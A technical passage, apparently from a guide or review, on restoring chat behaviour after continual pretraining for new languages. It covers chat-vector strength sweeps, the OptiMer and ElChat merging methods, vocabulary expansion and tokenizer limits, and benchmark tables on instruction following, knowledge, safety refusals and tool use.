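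### Searching for several strengths at once

Trying ten values of α is manageable, but some teams also want to combine several pretraining shifts, each with its own strength. Trying ten strengths for each of three shifts would require building and testing 1,000 models. Song and Utiyama's method, OptiMer, uses Bayesian optimization to reduce this to 100.

The search starts with 20 random combinations. The program builds each model and scores it on 100 questions from each chosen test. It then splits the past trials into a good group, for example the top 10%, and the rest. From these it estimates two densities: $\ell(\alpha)$ is high where good combinations are common, and $g(\alpha)$ is high where the others are. The next combination to try is the one that maximises

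$$\frac{\ell(\alpha)}{g(\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ here stands for the whole list of strengths. Each result updates the two estimates, so the search gradually concentrates on the promising region. At the end the program tests the top three combinations again on 300 questions per test and keeps the best.

The 100 trials took 8.6 hours on eight GPUs in parallel, and testing took about 90% of that time. Training one model on a mixture of the datasets took 128.9 hours, and a team would have to repeat the training for every mixture it tried.

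Song and Utiyama compared the search with equal weighting under four merging methods. TIES discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts between increases and decreases before adding the rest. DARE-TIES also drops changes at random, as DARE does. The figures are averages over the same nine tests.

| Method | Japanese and mathematics | Japanese and code | Japanese, Chinese and mathematics |
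|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mixed data, then 0.6 of the chat vector | 67.9 | 67.2 | 63.7 |
| Equal weights, plain addition | 60.6 | 65.3 | 58.3 |
| Equal weights, TIES | 52.7 | 60.2 | 50.4 |
| Equal weights, DARE | 67.7 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| Equal weights, DARE-TIES | 59.8 | 64.1 | 57.1 |
| Search (OptiMer) | 70.0 | 69.7 | 70.4 |

The search scored higher in every comparison in the table. But the model trained on Japanese alone averaged 70.2 with 0.6 of the chat vector added, as good as the search results. A developer with a single adapted base therefore has little reason to run a search and can sweep α directly.

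The search usually gave the chat vector a large weight and most of the pretraining shifts small ones. The chat vector's weight was 0.45 when the search aimed for Chinese test scores, 0.57 for Japanese and 0.93 for mathematics. The weights are a poor guide to which pretraining text was useful. For example, the Japanese search gave the Japanese shift a weight of only 0.06 and the mathematics shift 0.49.

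When Song and Utiyama also allowed negative weights, which subtract a shift, the Chinese score rose from 63.6 to 65.7 but the mathematics score fell from 82.9 to 82.1. Negative weights enlarge the search space, so 100 trials may miss the best combination.

A search can also weaken abilities it doesn't measure. The model tuned for Chinese scored 1.6 on a test of short programming problems, compared with 69.2 for the one tuned for Japanese. None of the tests covered refusal or the language of the answers, so a search like this could choose a strength that leaves the model unsafe. Developers should reject any combination that exceeds a fixed limit on unsafe answers, however well it scores otherwise.

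### Chat vectors of very different sizes

How much a strength of 1 changes the weights depends on how the chat model was trained. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for answers that a program could verify. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights about 30 times as much. In most layers, the L2 norm of its weight change was between 15 and 20, while the norm from reinforcement learning stayed below 1.

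The smaller change improved performance just as much. On six mathematics tests, the base model averaged 19.0, the fine-tuned model 44.1 and the reinforcement-learning model 45.5. The size of a chat vector therefore doesn't show how much it will improve performance, and dividing the vector by its norm to standardise α would be a mistake.

An α that works well for one donor may not work for another. Half of a large vector from supervised training is still a large change to the weights, but rounding to bfloat16 may erase part of a small vector from reinforcement learning once it is halved. Most donors went through several kinds of training, and a single α scales the weight changes from all of them equally. If the donor's developers published a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, a team can split the chat vector into two parts and give each its own α.

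Yuan and colleagues searched for two strengths of this kind, between 0 and 2. The strengths they found gave an average score of 49.3, compared with 47.8 when both strengths were 1 and 46.3 when both were 0.5. They had first removed the smaller weight changes, partly because 44.9% of the weights had moved in opposite directions in the two models. Two unrelated sets of changes would disagree about half the time, so this figure is not unusually high.

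The search does not need questions with known answers, which could help in a language with few tests. It used 64 questions and 20 hours of processor time. For each pair of strengths, the merged model answered every question several times, and the search favoured pairs that gave the same answer most often. A broken model can also repeat itself consistently, so the search was combined with a check of perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. These two checks would not be enough for chat behaviour, since a model that complied with every harmful request would also be consistent.

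Little evidence supports strengths well above 1 for models other than Llama. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merged five specialist models that handle both images and text. Using strengths that added up to 3 instead of 1 damaged the merged model. Further training repaired most of the damage, but the model still finished 0.6 points below the normal merge.

### Sweeping both strengths

A developer can scale the pretraining shift as well as the chat vector:

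$$\theta(\alpha, \beta) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \beta\delta + \alpha\tau.$$

*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche et al., 2026) uses this formula to adapt Gemma 3 to Chichewa and Māori, but its language change also includes supervised fine-tuning. *Enemray* (Ahmed, 2026) keeps Gemma 4's chat vector at full strength and multiplies the weight change from training on Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, by 0.7. Ahmed chose 0.7 without a search and then trained the model on example conversations.

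In *Soro* (2026), the adapted model had already learned to follow instructions in Tajik. The best mixture was about 80% of that model and 20% of Google's Gemma 3 chat model, for both sizes tested. As with Chinese-Alpaca, a model that could already chat needed only part of the donor's post-training. But the team chose the mixture by accuracy on Tajik benchmarks, which may not reflect whether the model refuses harmful requests.

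Lowering β is most useful when the repaired model answers in the right language but refuses too rarely. In the invented example from the previous section, continual pretraining took 4 points away from refusing, and the repaired model refused 27% of the time. With β = 0.7, continual pretraining takes away only 2.8 points, and the model refuses 55% of the time. Raising α to 1.24 has the same effect on this prompt and keeps all of the language training, but it also strengthens any tendency to answer in English.

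Song and Utiyama found that the weights moved in a nearly straight line during continual pretraining, so lowering β should resemble stopping training earlier. But applying only part of a large weight shift can work worse than applying all of it, so after long training the developer should test the scaled base on its own before adding the chat vector.

A basic sweep needs only a few models:

1. Collect prompts in the target language: ordinary requests, harmful requests, and questions about what the model learned in continual pretraining. Add a smaller set in English, and put every prompt in the donor's chat template.
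2. Decide what share of unsafe answers is acceptable before seeing any results.
3. Keep β at 1 and build models with α at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Save them in the number format planned for release.
4. For every answer, record the language, whether the model stopped properly, whether it did what the prompt asked, and whether the answer was safe. Calculate the unsafe rate separately for answers in the target language.
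5. Discard the strengths that exceed the safety limit and compare the rest on language and quality. Test 0.1 on either side of the best one. If several neighbouring values do equally well, choose one in the middle.
6. If refusals are still too rare at α = 1 but the language is right, repeat the test with β at 0.85 and 0.7.
7. Test the chosen model on new prompts, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

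A small set of safety prompts can't reliably show which of two similar chat vector strengths is safer. In Huang and colleagues' test, unsafe rates of 2.5% and 1.5% on insult prompts correspond to five and three answers out of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who wants an 80% chance of telling a 2% unsafe rate from a 4% one needs about 1,100 harmful prompts for each setting.

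If the model switches to English at every strength that keeps it safe, lowering β will probably make the language problem worse. It is then better to fine-tune the model on example answers in the target language and sweep α again.

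## New vocabularies and missing base models

Teams that adapt a model to a language such as Amharic or Telugu often add tokens, so its embedding tables no longer match those of the base and chat models used to compute the chat vector. Some companies also publish a chat model without its base, so no chat vector can be computed from it.

### Why some languages take so many tokens

Most developers build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which Churchill and Skiena describe in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The program starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Given only the phrase "she shakes shoes", it would first join "s" and "h". Real samples are mostly English, so most tokens are English words or pieces of them.

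Computers store an English letter as one byte but a Telugu or Amharic letter as three, so a letter whose bytes the tokenizer never joined takes three tokens. Churchill and Skiena compared 997 sentences with their English translations. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the Telugu sentences took 8.44 times as many tokens as the English ones. With GPT-4o's larger vocabulary, the Telugu sentences took only 1.96 times as many tokens as the English ones, but the Amharic sentences still took 5.91 times as many. People who write in these languages wait longer because a model generates one token at a time. They also pay more and can fit less text into a prompt.

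Many tokenizers also break up Telugu words before building any tokens. They first split text into runs of letters, and no token can span two runs. Telugu writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, classes these signs as marks rather than letters, so a word breaks at nearly every vowel sign. Amharic words stay whole at this step because each character represents a consonant and its vowel together and counts as one letter.

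These breaks limit what new tokens can achieve. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, calculated the limit for Nepali, which has the same kind of vowel signs. However many tokens a developer adds to Llama 3 or Qwen3 in the usual way, Nepali will still take about 2.2 times as many tokens as English. Expansion can therefore halve the count for Qwen3, which starts at 4.42 times as many, but can save at most 15% for Llama 3, which starts at 2.58. When Chaudhary also changed the splitting rule, adding 32,000 tokens brought Nepali's token count level with English. Qwen3.5 already has a similar rule and takes 2.20 times as many tokens for Nepali without any expansion. Counting tokens on a sample of translated text is worthwhile before deciding to expand.

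### How developers add tokens

For their experiments in seven languages, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a separate tokenizer on text in the target language. They picked its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the original model lacked and added them to the vocabulary. Each token needs a row in both the model's input table and its output table, so each table grew by 10,000 rows. (Some small models use a single table for both.)

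The new rows need starting values. A common choice is the average of the rows for the pieces into which the old tokenizer cuts the new token:

$$E[t] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E[t_i],$$

where $E[t]$ is the row for the new token $t$, and $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are its old pieces. A Telugu word that used to take six tokens starts at the average of those six rows.

Other methods use different starting values. In *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), the row for every new Amharic or Tigrinya token starts as the average of all existing rows, so the new rows are identical until training separates them. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) describes copying part of each new row from an English counterpart and keeping the two tied throughout training. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) proposes deriving the rows from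 the model's internal activity, an approach aimed at low-resource languages in non-Latin scripts.

Continual pretraining then has to turn these guesses into useful rows. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues at Liquid AI nearly doubled the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model (*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026). They first trained only the new rows, on 600 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 400 billion. Training everything at once had damaged parts of the model that already worked, and training the old rows while the rest of the model stayed frozen also did harm. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a similar first stage of about 3 billion tokens, with a check that the old rows stay bit-for-bit identical.

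### Rows without an entry in the chat vector

The chat vector has no entries for tokens the developer added later, because neither donor model has rows for them. Adding 10,000 tokens to Llama 3.1 8B leaves about 82 million weights without an entry.

The usual workaround is to add the chat vector only to the layers between the two tables. Huang and colleagues did this with Breeze, whose vocabulary is a different size from Mistral 7B's, after halving the chat vector. The resulting model still outscored Breeze's official chat version, so a model can become a good assistant without the changes that post-training made to the tables.

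Breeze was probably an easy case, because its vector came from a Mistral chat model that marks the user's turn with ordinary characters and ends its answers with the same token that ends a document. The base model had already learned all of these. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 use special tokens that rarely or never occur in raw text. If a developer leaves out the tables, those tokens keep their rows from the adapted base model, but post-training fitted the changes in the other layers to the chat model's rows. The repaired model may then fail to detect where a user's message ends. It may also score the token that ends its own answer too low and keep writing.

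For donors like these, the developer can copy the handful of rows for the template's special tokens from the chat model into both tables. The program must find each row by the token's text, because expansion can renumber the vocabulary. In Smith and colleagues' model, 63,151 old tokens kept their text but got new numbers, so adding the chat vector by row number would have changed the wrong tokens.

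The developer can also add the chat vector to the remaining old rows, matched in the same way. If those rows stayed frozen throughout continual pretraining, this gives exactly the chat model's rows. The chat vector has no entry for a new token, but the developer could estimate one by averaging the entries for the token's old pieces. Subtraction would give the same result if both donor models had received the new token through the averaging formula. Continual pretraining has changed the new row since then, so only a test can show whether the estimate helps.

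Keeping the original vocabulary avoids the problem and doesn't always reduce quality. Chaudhary trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B on a gigabyte each of Nepali and English, and both models predicted unseen Nepali best with the original tokenizer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that new tokens helped when they trained the Llama 3.1 8B base. On Belebele, a reading test with four choices per question, the base averaged 61% with new tokens and 35% without, compared with 50% before this training. The effect on quality seems to depend on the model and the training, so speed is the clearer reason to expand the vocabulary. The adapted models with new tokens generated text in the target languages two to six times as fast as the original chat models.

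### Starting from the chat model

A developer needs a base model both to compute a chat vector and to have a model to adapt. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, as of 2025 Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4, LG's EXAONE 3.5, Almawave's Velvet and the Trillion models were available only as chat models. Microsoft withheld the Phi base models for safety reasons. A company may release a base model later, so the download page is worth checking first.

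Their method, ElChat, needs only the chat model and raw text:

1. Add tokens to the chat model and train it on raw text in the target language, without the chat template.
2. Merge the layers of the trained model with those of the original chat model, leaving out the input and output tables.
3. Copy the rows for the template's special tokens from the original chat model into both tables.

The merge uses spherical interpolation. If $w_s$ holds a layer's original weights, $w_t$ its trained weights and $\Omega$ the angle between them, the merged layer is

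$$\frac{\sin((1-s)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,w_s + \frac{\sin(s\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,w_t,$$

where $s$ is the share given to the trained model. Unlike a plain average, this doesn't shorten the result when the two sets of weights point in different directions. For small angles the difference hardly matters. At 10 degrees and $s = 0.5$, each set of weights gets a factor of 0.502 instead of 0.5. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried plain averaging and got similar results.

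With a plain weighted average, the merged layer is the chat model's layer plus a fraction $s$ of the change from continual pretraining. This is close to adding the full chat vector and scaling down the pretraining shift by the factor β from the previous section. But here the shift comes from continually pretraining the chat model, so the base model isn't needed.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. For each language, the group trained on 500 million tokens and updated only the two tables, the first two layers and the last two. The merge therefore affected only those four layers, with a weight for the trained model of 0.7 in the first and last layers and 0.5 in the other two. For comparison, the group trained each base model the same way and added the chat vector.

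### ElChat against the chat vector

IFEval, GSM8K and MT-Bench are in English, and their figures are averages over the models adapted to the seven languages. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations, which another model scored out of 5. The last two columns give accuracy on school mathematics problems in Bengali and Telugu.

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MT-Bench | Bengali maths | Telugu maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
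| Qwen2.5 7B, original chat model | 70 | 70 | 4.19 | 23 | 6 |
| Chat model after training, no repair | 40 | 51 | 3.37 | 39 | 27 |
| Chat vector | 39 | 50 | 3.31 | 60 | 27 |
| ElChat | 54 | 70 | 3.61 | 46 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original chat model | 73 | 84 | 3.93 | 30 | 12 |
| Chat model after training, no repair | 34 | 33 | 2.52 | 26 | 28 |
| Chat vector | 38 | 33 | 3.04 | 31 | 24 |
| ElChat | 47 | 58 | 2.92 | 51 | 41 |

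ElChat did better on most of these tests. The chat vector led on MT-Bench with Llama and, by a wide margin, on Bengali mathematics with Qwen2.5. With Qwen2.5, the chat vector did no better in English than the chat model that had received no repair.

Scores varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. With the chat vector, the Qwen2.5 model adapted to Burmese solved 73% of the English GSM8K problems, while the one adapted to Tamil solved 11%. ElChat's scores ranged only from 66% to 74%. It's more likely that some of the models handled the conversation format badly than that they lost the ability to do arithmetic in English. The base model and the chat vector were the same every time, and it's hard to see why Tamil text would erase that ability when Burmese text did not.

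The ablation in which Yamaguchi and colleagues left out one step of ElChat at a time supports this. The results below are for Llama 3.1, and the target-language mathematics column averages the Bengali and Telugu scores.

| Steps after training the chat model | IFEval | GSM8K | Target-language maths | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 33 | 27 | 2.52 |
| Copy special tokens only | 34 | 40 | 37 | 2.53 |
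| Merge only | 39 | 37 | 32 | 2.65 |
| Merge and copy | 47 | 58 | 46 | 2.92 |

The two steps raised the GSM8K score by 7 and 4 points separately, and by 25 points together. Since copying a few rows can't teach a model arithmetic, it probably lets the model use ability the layers still have, and it works better once the merge has moved those layers back towards the weights the special tokens were trained with.

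This also affects how to read the comparison with the chat vector. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't report how they treated the input and output tables when they added the vector, or at what strength they added it. Without the copying step, ElChat did only slightly better than the chat vector on IFEval and GSM8K, so restored special tokens could account for much of ElChat's lead. A fair test would compare ElChat with a chat vector model that had the same rows copied back, but they did not run one.

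Neither method was better overall in the target languages. With Qwen2.5, the chat vector averaged 75% on Belebele and ElChat 69%, but ElChat translated better from English. With Llama 3.1, ElChat scored 59% on Belebele and the chat vector 47%, but the chat vector translated better from English. The adapted Llama base had scored 61% before the chat vector was added, and the original chat model scored 54%. Neither method was consistently better on the safety tests either.

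Both repairs left the models far below the originals in open-ended English conversation. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model picks a model's answer over GPT-4's, the original Qwen2.5 won 31% of comparisons, ElChat about 17% and the chat vector about 2%. The original Llama 3.1 won 34%, and both repaired versions won less than 3%. The group ran this test only on the models adapted to Amharic, Bengali and Telugu.

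The main weakness of the evidence is that almost all of the chat tests are in English. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite a lack of good tests in the other languages and earlier findings that model judges are unreliable in Amharic. The mathematics problems are the only conversational test in the target languages, but they cover just two of the seven and are scored only on the final number. In one Bengali problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five don't grow. ElChat gave the right answer, 25, but explained that Ryan had not planted five of them. The study provides no direct evidence that either method produces an assistant that follows instructions in languages such as Burmese or Sinhala.

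### A newer model and languages it already knows

The group repeated the comparison with Qwen3 14B in Amharic, Bengali and Telugu, this time giving the trained model a share of 0.9 in the merge. They also trained the chat model without adding tokens. The table shows scores on the English tests, averaged over the three languages.

| Qwen3 14B | IFEval | GSM8K | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
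|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 65 | 83 | 4.24 | 30.7 |
| Trained without new tokens, no repair | 61 | 83 | 4.18 | 20.5 |
| Chat vector | 30 | 45 | 3.71 | 6.1 |
| ElChat | 60 | 81 | 4.02 | 9.1 |

The chat vector barely worked on models with expanded vocabularies. In Amharic, adding it lowered the expanded base model's IFEval score from 27 to 24. In mathematics, however, it did about as well as ElChat in Bengali (47% against 48%) and better in Telugu (28% against 22%).

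Training the Qwen3 chat model without adding tokens to its vocabulary preserved its English chat ability best, with no repair. This didn't hold for Llama 3.1, whose chat model scored only 30 on IFEval after the same training. The approach may have worked for Qwen3 because the model could already handle two of the three languages. Its developer, Alibaba, lists Bengali and Telugu as supported, but not Amharic. The AlpacaEval win rate after training without new tokens was 24% for Bengali and 27% for Telugu, but 10% for Amharic.

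The new tokens clearly hurt performance in the two supported languages. On a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test, the original chat model scored 58% in Bengali. It scored 57% after training without new tokens. With new tokens, it scored 40% using ElChat and 39% using the chat vector. Telugu followed the same pattern. In Amharic, all three methods improved on the original 37%, and the two with new tokens did best, at 51% and 52%. If a model already handles the target language well, changing its vocabulary makes sense only when the developer has a strong need for speed.

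## How much instruction following and knowledge the repaired model keeps

When the vocabulary was expanded, the chat vector often recovered little of the original model's ability to converse in English. When the vocabulary stays the same, every weight in the adapted base has a matching entry in the vector, and the results are much better. The most thorough tests with an unchanged vocabulary cover Traditional Chinese, recent news and an invented biography, all with the vector at full strength.

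### Conversation in Traditional Chinese

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of turning Llama 2 13B into a Traditional Chinese assistant, all of which included continual pretraining. They asked each model 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 scored the answers for usefulness, relevance, correctness, detail and language, treating its own answer to each question as worth 10 points. The researchers ran the test with and without a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation.

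| Model | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted base, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.04 |
| Adapted base, fine-tuned on example answers | 6.13 | 5.50 |
| Adapted base, fine-tuned, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.06 |
| Chat model, continually pretrained and fine-tuned | 6.46 | 5.89 |

The chat vector alone beat fine-tuning on about 80,000 example answers by 0.9 points. GPT-4 wrote those examples and also scored the models, so any preference it has for its own style should have favoured the fine-tuned model. If scores for single answers vary by 2 or 3 points, an average over 80 questions is uncertain by about 0.3. The lead over fine-tuning is probably real, but the gap between the chat vector alone (7.03) and fine-tuning followed by the chat vector (7.37) could be chance. That gap grows to a full point with a system prompt, so fine-tuning first seems to help most when the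 model has one to follow.

The vector doesn't always beat fine-tuning. Chinese-LLaMA scored half a point lower with the vector alone than after its developers' fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the vector, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned version. How the two methods compare probably depends on the quality of the example answers. Scores in different languages aren't comparable because the group gave GPT-4 its scoring instructions in different languages, as English instructions had worked poorly for judging the Korean models.

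Each fine-tuning example contained one question and one answer, so this data couldn't have taught a model to carry on a longer conversation. In one published dialogue, the user asks the model to remember a lightning bolt. The chat model that had been continually pretrained and fine-tuned forgot it. The base model that had also been continually pretrained and fine-tuned, but with the chat vector added, remembered it. The vector presumably supplied this ability, but this is only one example, and it doesn't include a model with the vector and no fine-tuning.

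Adding the vector also preserved much more of the model's English than fine-tuning did. The group tested this on Llama 2 7B models that it trained later, on different data.

| Llama 2 7B model | English questions | Traditional Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Adapted base, fine-tuned | 1.64 | 6.33 |
| Adapted base, chat vector | 7.04 | 6.58 |

The fine-tuned model's English score is so low that it may have answered many of the English questions in Chinese. Whatever the cause, a team whose users write in both languages has good reason to use the vector.

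The evidence that the model keeps its knowledge is weaker. On TMMLU+, a test of 66 subjects in Traditional Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter adapted base scored 25.9% without the chat vector and 26.9% with it. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started so close to that level that its score could hardly have fallen even if it had lost knowledge, though Huang and colleagues take the result as a sign that it kept most of what it had learned.

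### Instruction following after a billion tokens of news

Jindal and colleagues provide better evidence on knowledge, because Llama 3 8B starts well above chance on the tests they used. They trained the base model on news, added Llama 3's chat vector, and compared the result with the chat model trained on the same news. The figures below are for training on a billion tokens. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning.

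| Test | Original chat model | Chat model after news | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, most lenient score | 53.4 | 41.0 | 57.8 |
| IFEval, strictest score | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, answer in any form | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, answer in the required form | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |
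| Average of all 16 scores | 62.9 | 58.0 | 63.1 |

The repaired model did about as well as the original chat model, or better, on every test here except GSM8K. IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so the repaired model's 4-point lead over the original could be chance, but its 17-point lead over the news-trained chat model is too large to be chance. Increasing the news training from 100 million to 500 million tokens didn't noticeably weaken the repair, since the lenient IFEval score fell only from 57.7 to 56.5.

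The knowledge scores are also reassuring, but they measure general knowledge that the model mostly had already. None of the nine tests covers the news articles, so the scores don't show whether the repaired model retains what it learned from them.

The last GSM8K row shows a serious failure that is not visible in the average. The strict score accepts an answer only if four hash marks precede the final number. On this score, the repaired model did worse than the chat model that had received no repair, and it fell 25 points below the original. Because this is only one of 16 scores, it lowers the average by 1.6 points, which small gains elsewhere offset.

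Dividing the strict score by the lenient one gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers had the wrong layout:

$$\text{share in the wrong layout} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{strict score}}{\text{lenient score}}.$$

| Tokens of news | Base model (%) | Chat model (%) | Base model with chat vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 million | 29 | 6 | 37 |
| 500 million | 23 | 12 | 25 |
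| 1 billion | 17 | 19 | 32 |

The base model began to lose the layout within the first 100 million tokens, before anyone added a vector, and the vector didn't restore it. Unlike in the chat model, the problem did not grow steadily with more text. Adding a vector doesn't cause this failure by itself. When Jindal and colleagues added Llama 3.1's vector to a Llama 3 base that had seen no extra news, the lenient and strict scores were almost identical, at 75.1 and 75.0.

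One possible explanation is that training on news made the base model worse at copying a pattern from its prompt. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe saw a similar loss when they adapted models to new languages without any English text. The chat vector may then have led the model to finish its answers as the donor usually does, for example with a full sentence. Reading the answers would show whether this explanation is right.

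Many applications pass a model's answers to another program that needs an exact layout. Developers should count correct answers both ways and test the adapted base model the same way. If the base model can no longer produce the layout, changing the donor is unlikely to help much.

The group later published a workshop version, *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, with experiments that also go up to a billion tokens. In a 2025 summary, *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost*, one of its authors writes that the vector restores performance nearly to its original level and sometimes above it. This claim is consistent with the 2024 averages but not with the strict GSM8K scores.

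In the 2024 tests, Llama 3's chat vector also raised the scores of Llama3-DocChat, a version of Llama 3 that Cerebras fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. Its lenient IFEval score rose from 38.3 to 49.6 and its average from 57.5 to 62.1. Those tests didn't include questions about documents, but according to *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost*, the vector did not harm the model's ability to answer them.

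### New facts, tool calls and code

Cao and colleagues tested whether a repaired model retains what it learned in continual pretraining. They trained the Llama 3.1 base models on an invented biography, roughly 1,200 words long, of a neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy. The training used at most about half a million tokens, enough for some 300 passes through the biography. They then added Llama 3.1's chat vector.

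The repaired models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters each answered 46 of the 60 questions correctly (76.7%), while Meta's chat models answered none correctly. A Llama 3.1 chat model graded the answers with the biography in its prompt. With so few questions, the repaired models' true accuracy could be from about 65% to 85%.

In the published answers, the models could use the new knowledge but weren't always precise. When asked for Dr. Fantasy's real name, the smaller model gave it and then recited the next sentences of the biography almost word for word. The larger model added two words to the title of his dissertation. Meta's smaller chat model answered both questions correctly when the biography was in its prompt, which is a simpler solution for a text this short. The comparison doesn't include the adapted base model without the vector, so it doesn't show whether adding the vector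 made the model lose any of the new knowledge.

The group also repeated the standard tests. In MBPP, as in HumanEval, the model writes short Python programs. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and in BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the model has to call software tools.

| Test | 8B chat model | 8B repaired | 70B chat model | 70B repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
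| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 29.2 | 46.7 | 42.6 |
| MBPP | 70.4 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 68.8 | 61.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |

The repaired models kept their general knowledge and instruction following at both sizes, as in the news experiment. Tool calling, measured by BFCL, declined most, by 11 points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one. The 4-point loss is uncertain because the same 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 77.9 in another of the group's comparisons, so BFCL scores can vary by about 2 points.

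The evidence for a loss in coding is weaker. The smaller model's 9-point drop on HumanEval means it solved 15 fewer of the 164 problems, and its MBPP score rose slightly. The 7-point drop in multilingual mathematics also appeared only in the smaller model.

These losses are surprising after so little training. Without training on the biography, adding the vector would have reproduced Meta's chat model exactly, so apart from test variation, the whole loss must come from training on the half-million tokens. A vector can preserve tool use when added to a different base. When Cao and colleagues added Llama 3's vector to the unadapted Llama 3.1 8B base, the result scored 60.9 on BFCL, compared with 60.1 for Llama 3's own chat model.

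The group suggests three possible causes for the declines: an imperfect transfer, variation in the test set-up, and the lack of a final training phase with a falling learning rate. Repetition is another possible cause, because training on one text hundreds of times may distort a model more than training on the same number of tokens of varied text. An ordinary training run could therefore do less damage to tool calls, but it could also do more, since it usually involves thousands of times as much text.

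Strict layouts and tool calls probably get worse first because they leave little room for error. A single wrong character can make a tool call fail, while a multiple-choice answer is still correct if the style changes. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* describes a similar weakness in specialist models that had no chat vector. After continual pretraining on code, a model might answer a question about a US president and then add program code, sometimes with the answer inside it. Examples in the prompt reduced the problem in those models, but Jindal and colleagues' repaired model failed even with five examples.

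A developer can therefore expect a repaired model to keep most of its general knowledge and its ability to follow ordinary instructions. Exact formatting, tool calls and coding need separate tests, although the evidence of a loss in coding is weaker.

### Larger amounts of text

The training runs in these experiments range from half a million to 3.1 billion tokens. GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese version of Gemma 3 4B, had a longer run, on about 13 billion tokens of scientific articles, Wikipedia and other text. A centre at the Federal University of Goiás built it with several partners, including Google DeepMind. They restored its chat behaviour with Jindal and colleagues' method, without fine-tuning.

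CEIA-UFG's *Gemma 3 Gaia PT BR 4b it*, the model's documentation, compares it with Google's chat model on Portuguese multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Google's chat model (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENEM 2024 (school-leaving exam) | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| ENEM, general set | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| BlueX | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| OAB (bar exam) | 45.0 | 44.2 |

The repair clearly didn't collapse after 13 billion tokens of extra training. But the benefit of that training is hard to see, since the gain on the 2024 exam is at most eight questions out of 180. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether the model still follows formats or calls tools.

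Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model* reports the impression of one early user, a public audit court in Goiás. The court tried the model on documents and found that it explained the context of a question in more detail than Google's chat model, without straying into unrelated matters. CEIA-UFG warns that GAIA will be significantly worse in languages other than Portuguese, but gives no scores. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Chinese model had a good English result, so a team that needs both English and the newly added language should test both.

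The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Japanese chat models in Swallow-LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024) combine fine-tuning with a chat vector, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed.

Lin and colleagues tested much longer training by exchanging mathematics vectors between OLMo 2 checkpoints. Moving a vector to a later checkpoint is the same operation as adding a chat vector after continual pretraining. OLMo 2 7B processed about 4 million tokens per step, which gives the approximate token counts below. The last column is the gain from the transferred vector divided by the gain from fine-tuning the later checkpoint directly.

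| From → to | Training in between (tokens) | GSM8K without vector | With transferred vector | With direct fine-tuning | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early → middle of stage 1 | 1.2 trillion | 19.4 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 23 |
| Middle → end of stage 1 | 1.3 trillion | 24.4 | 39.8 | 60.4 | 43 |
| End of stage 1 → middle of stage 2 | 25 billion | 64.5 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 37 |
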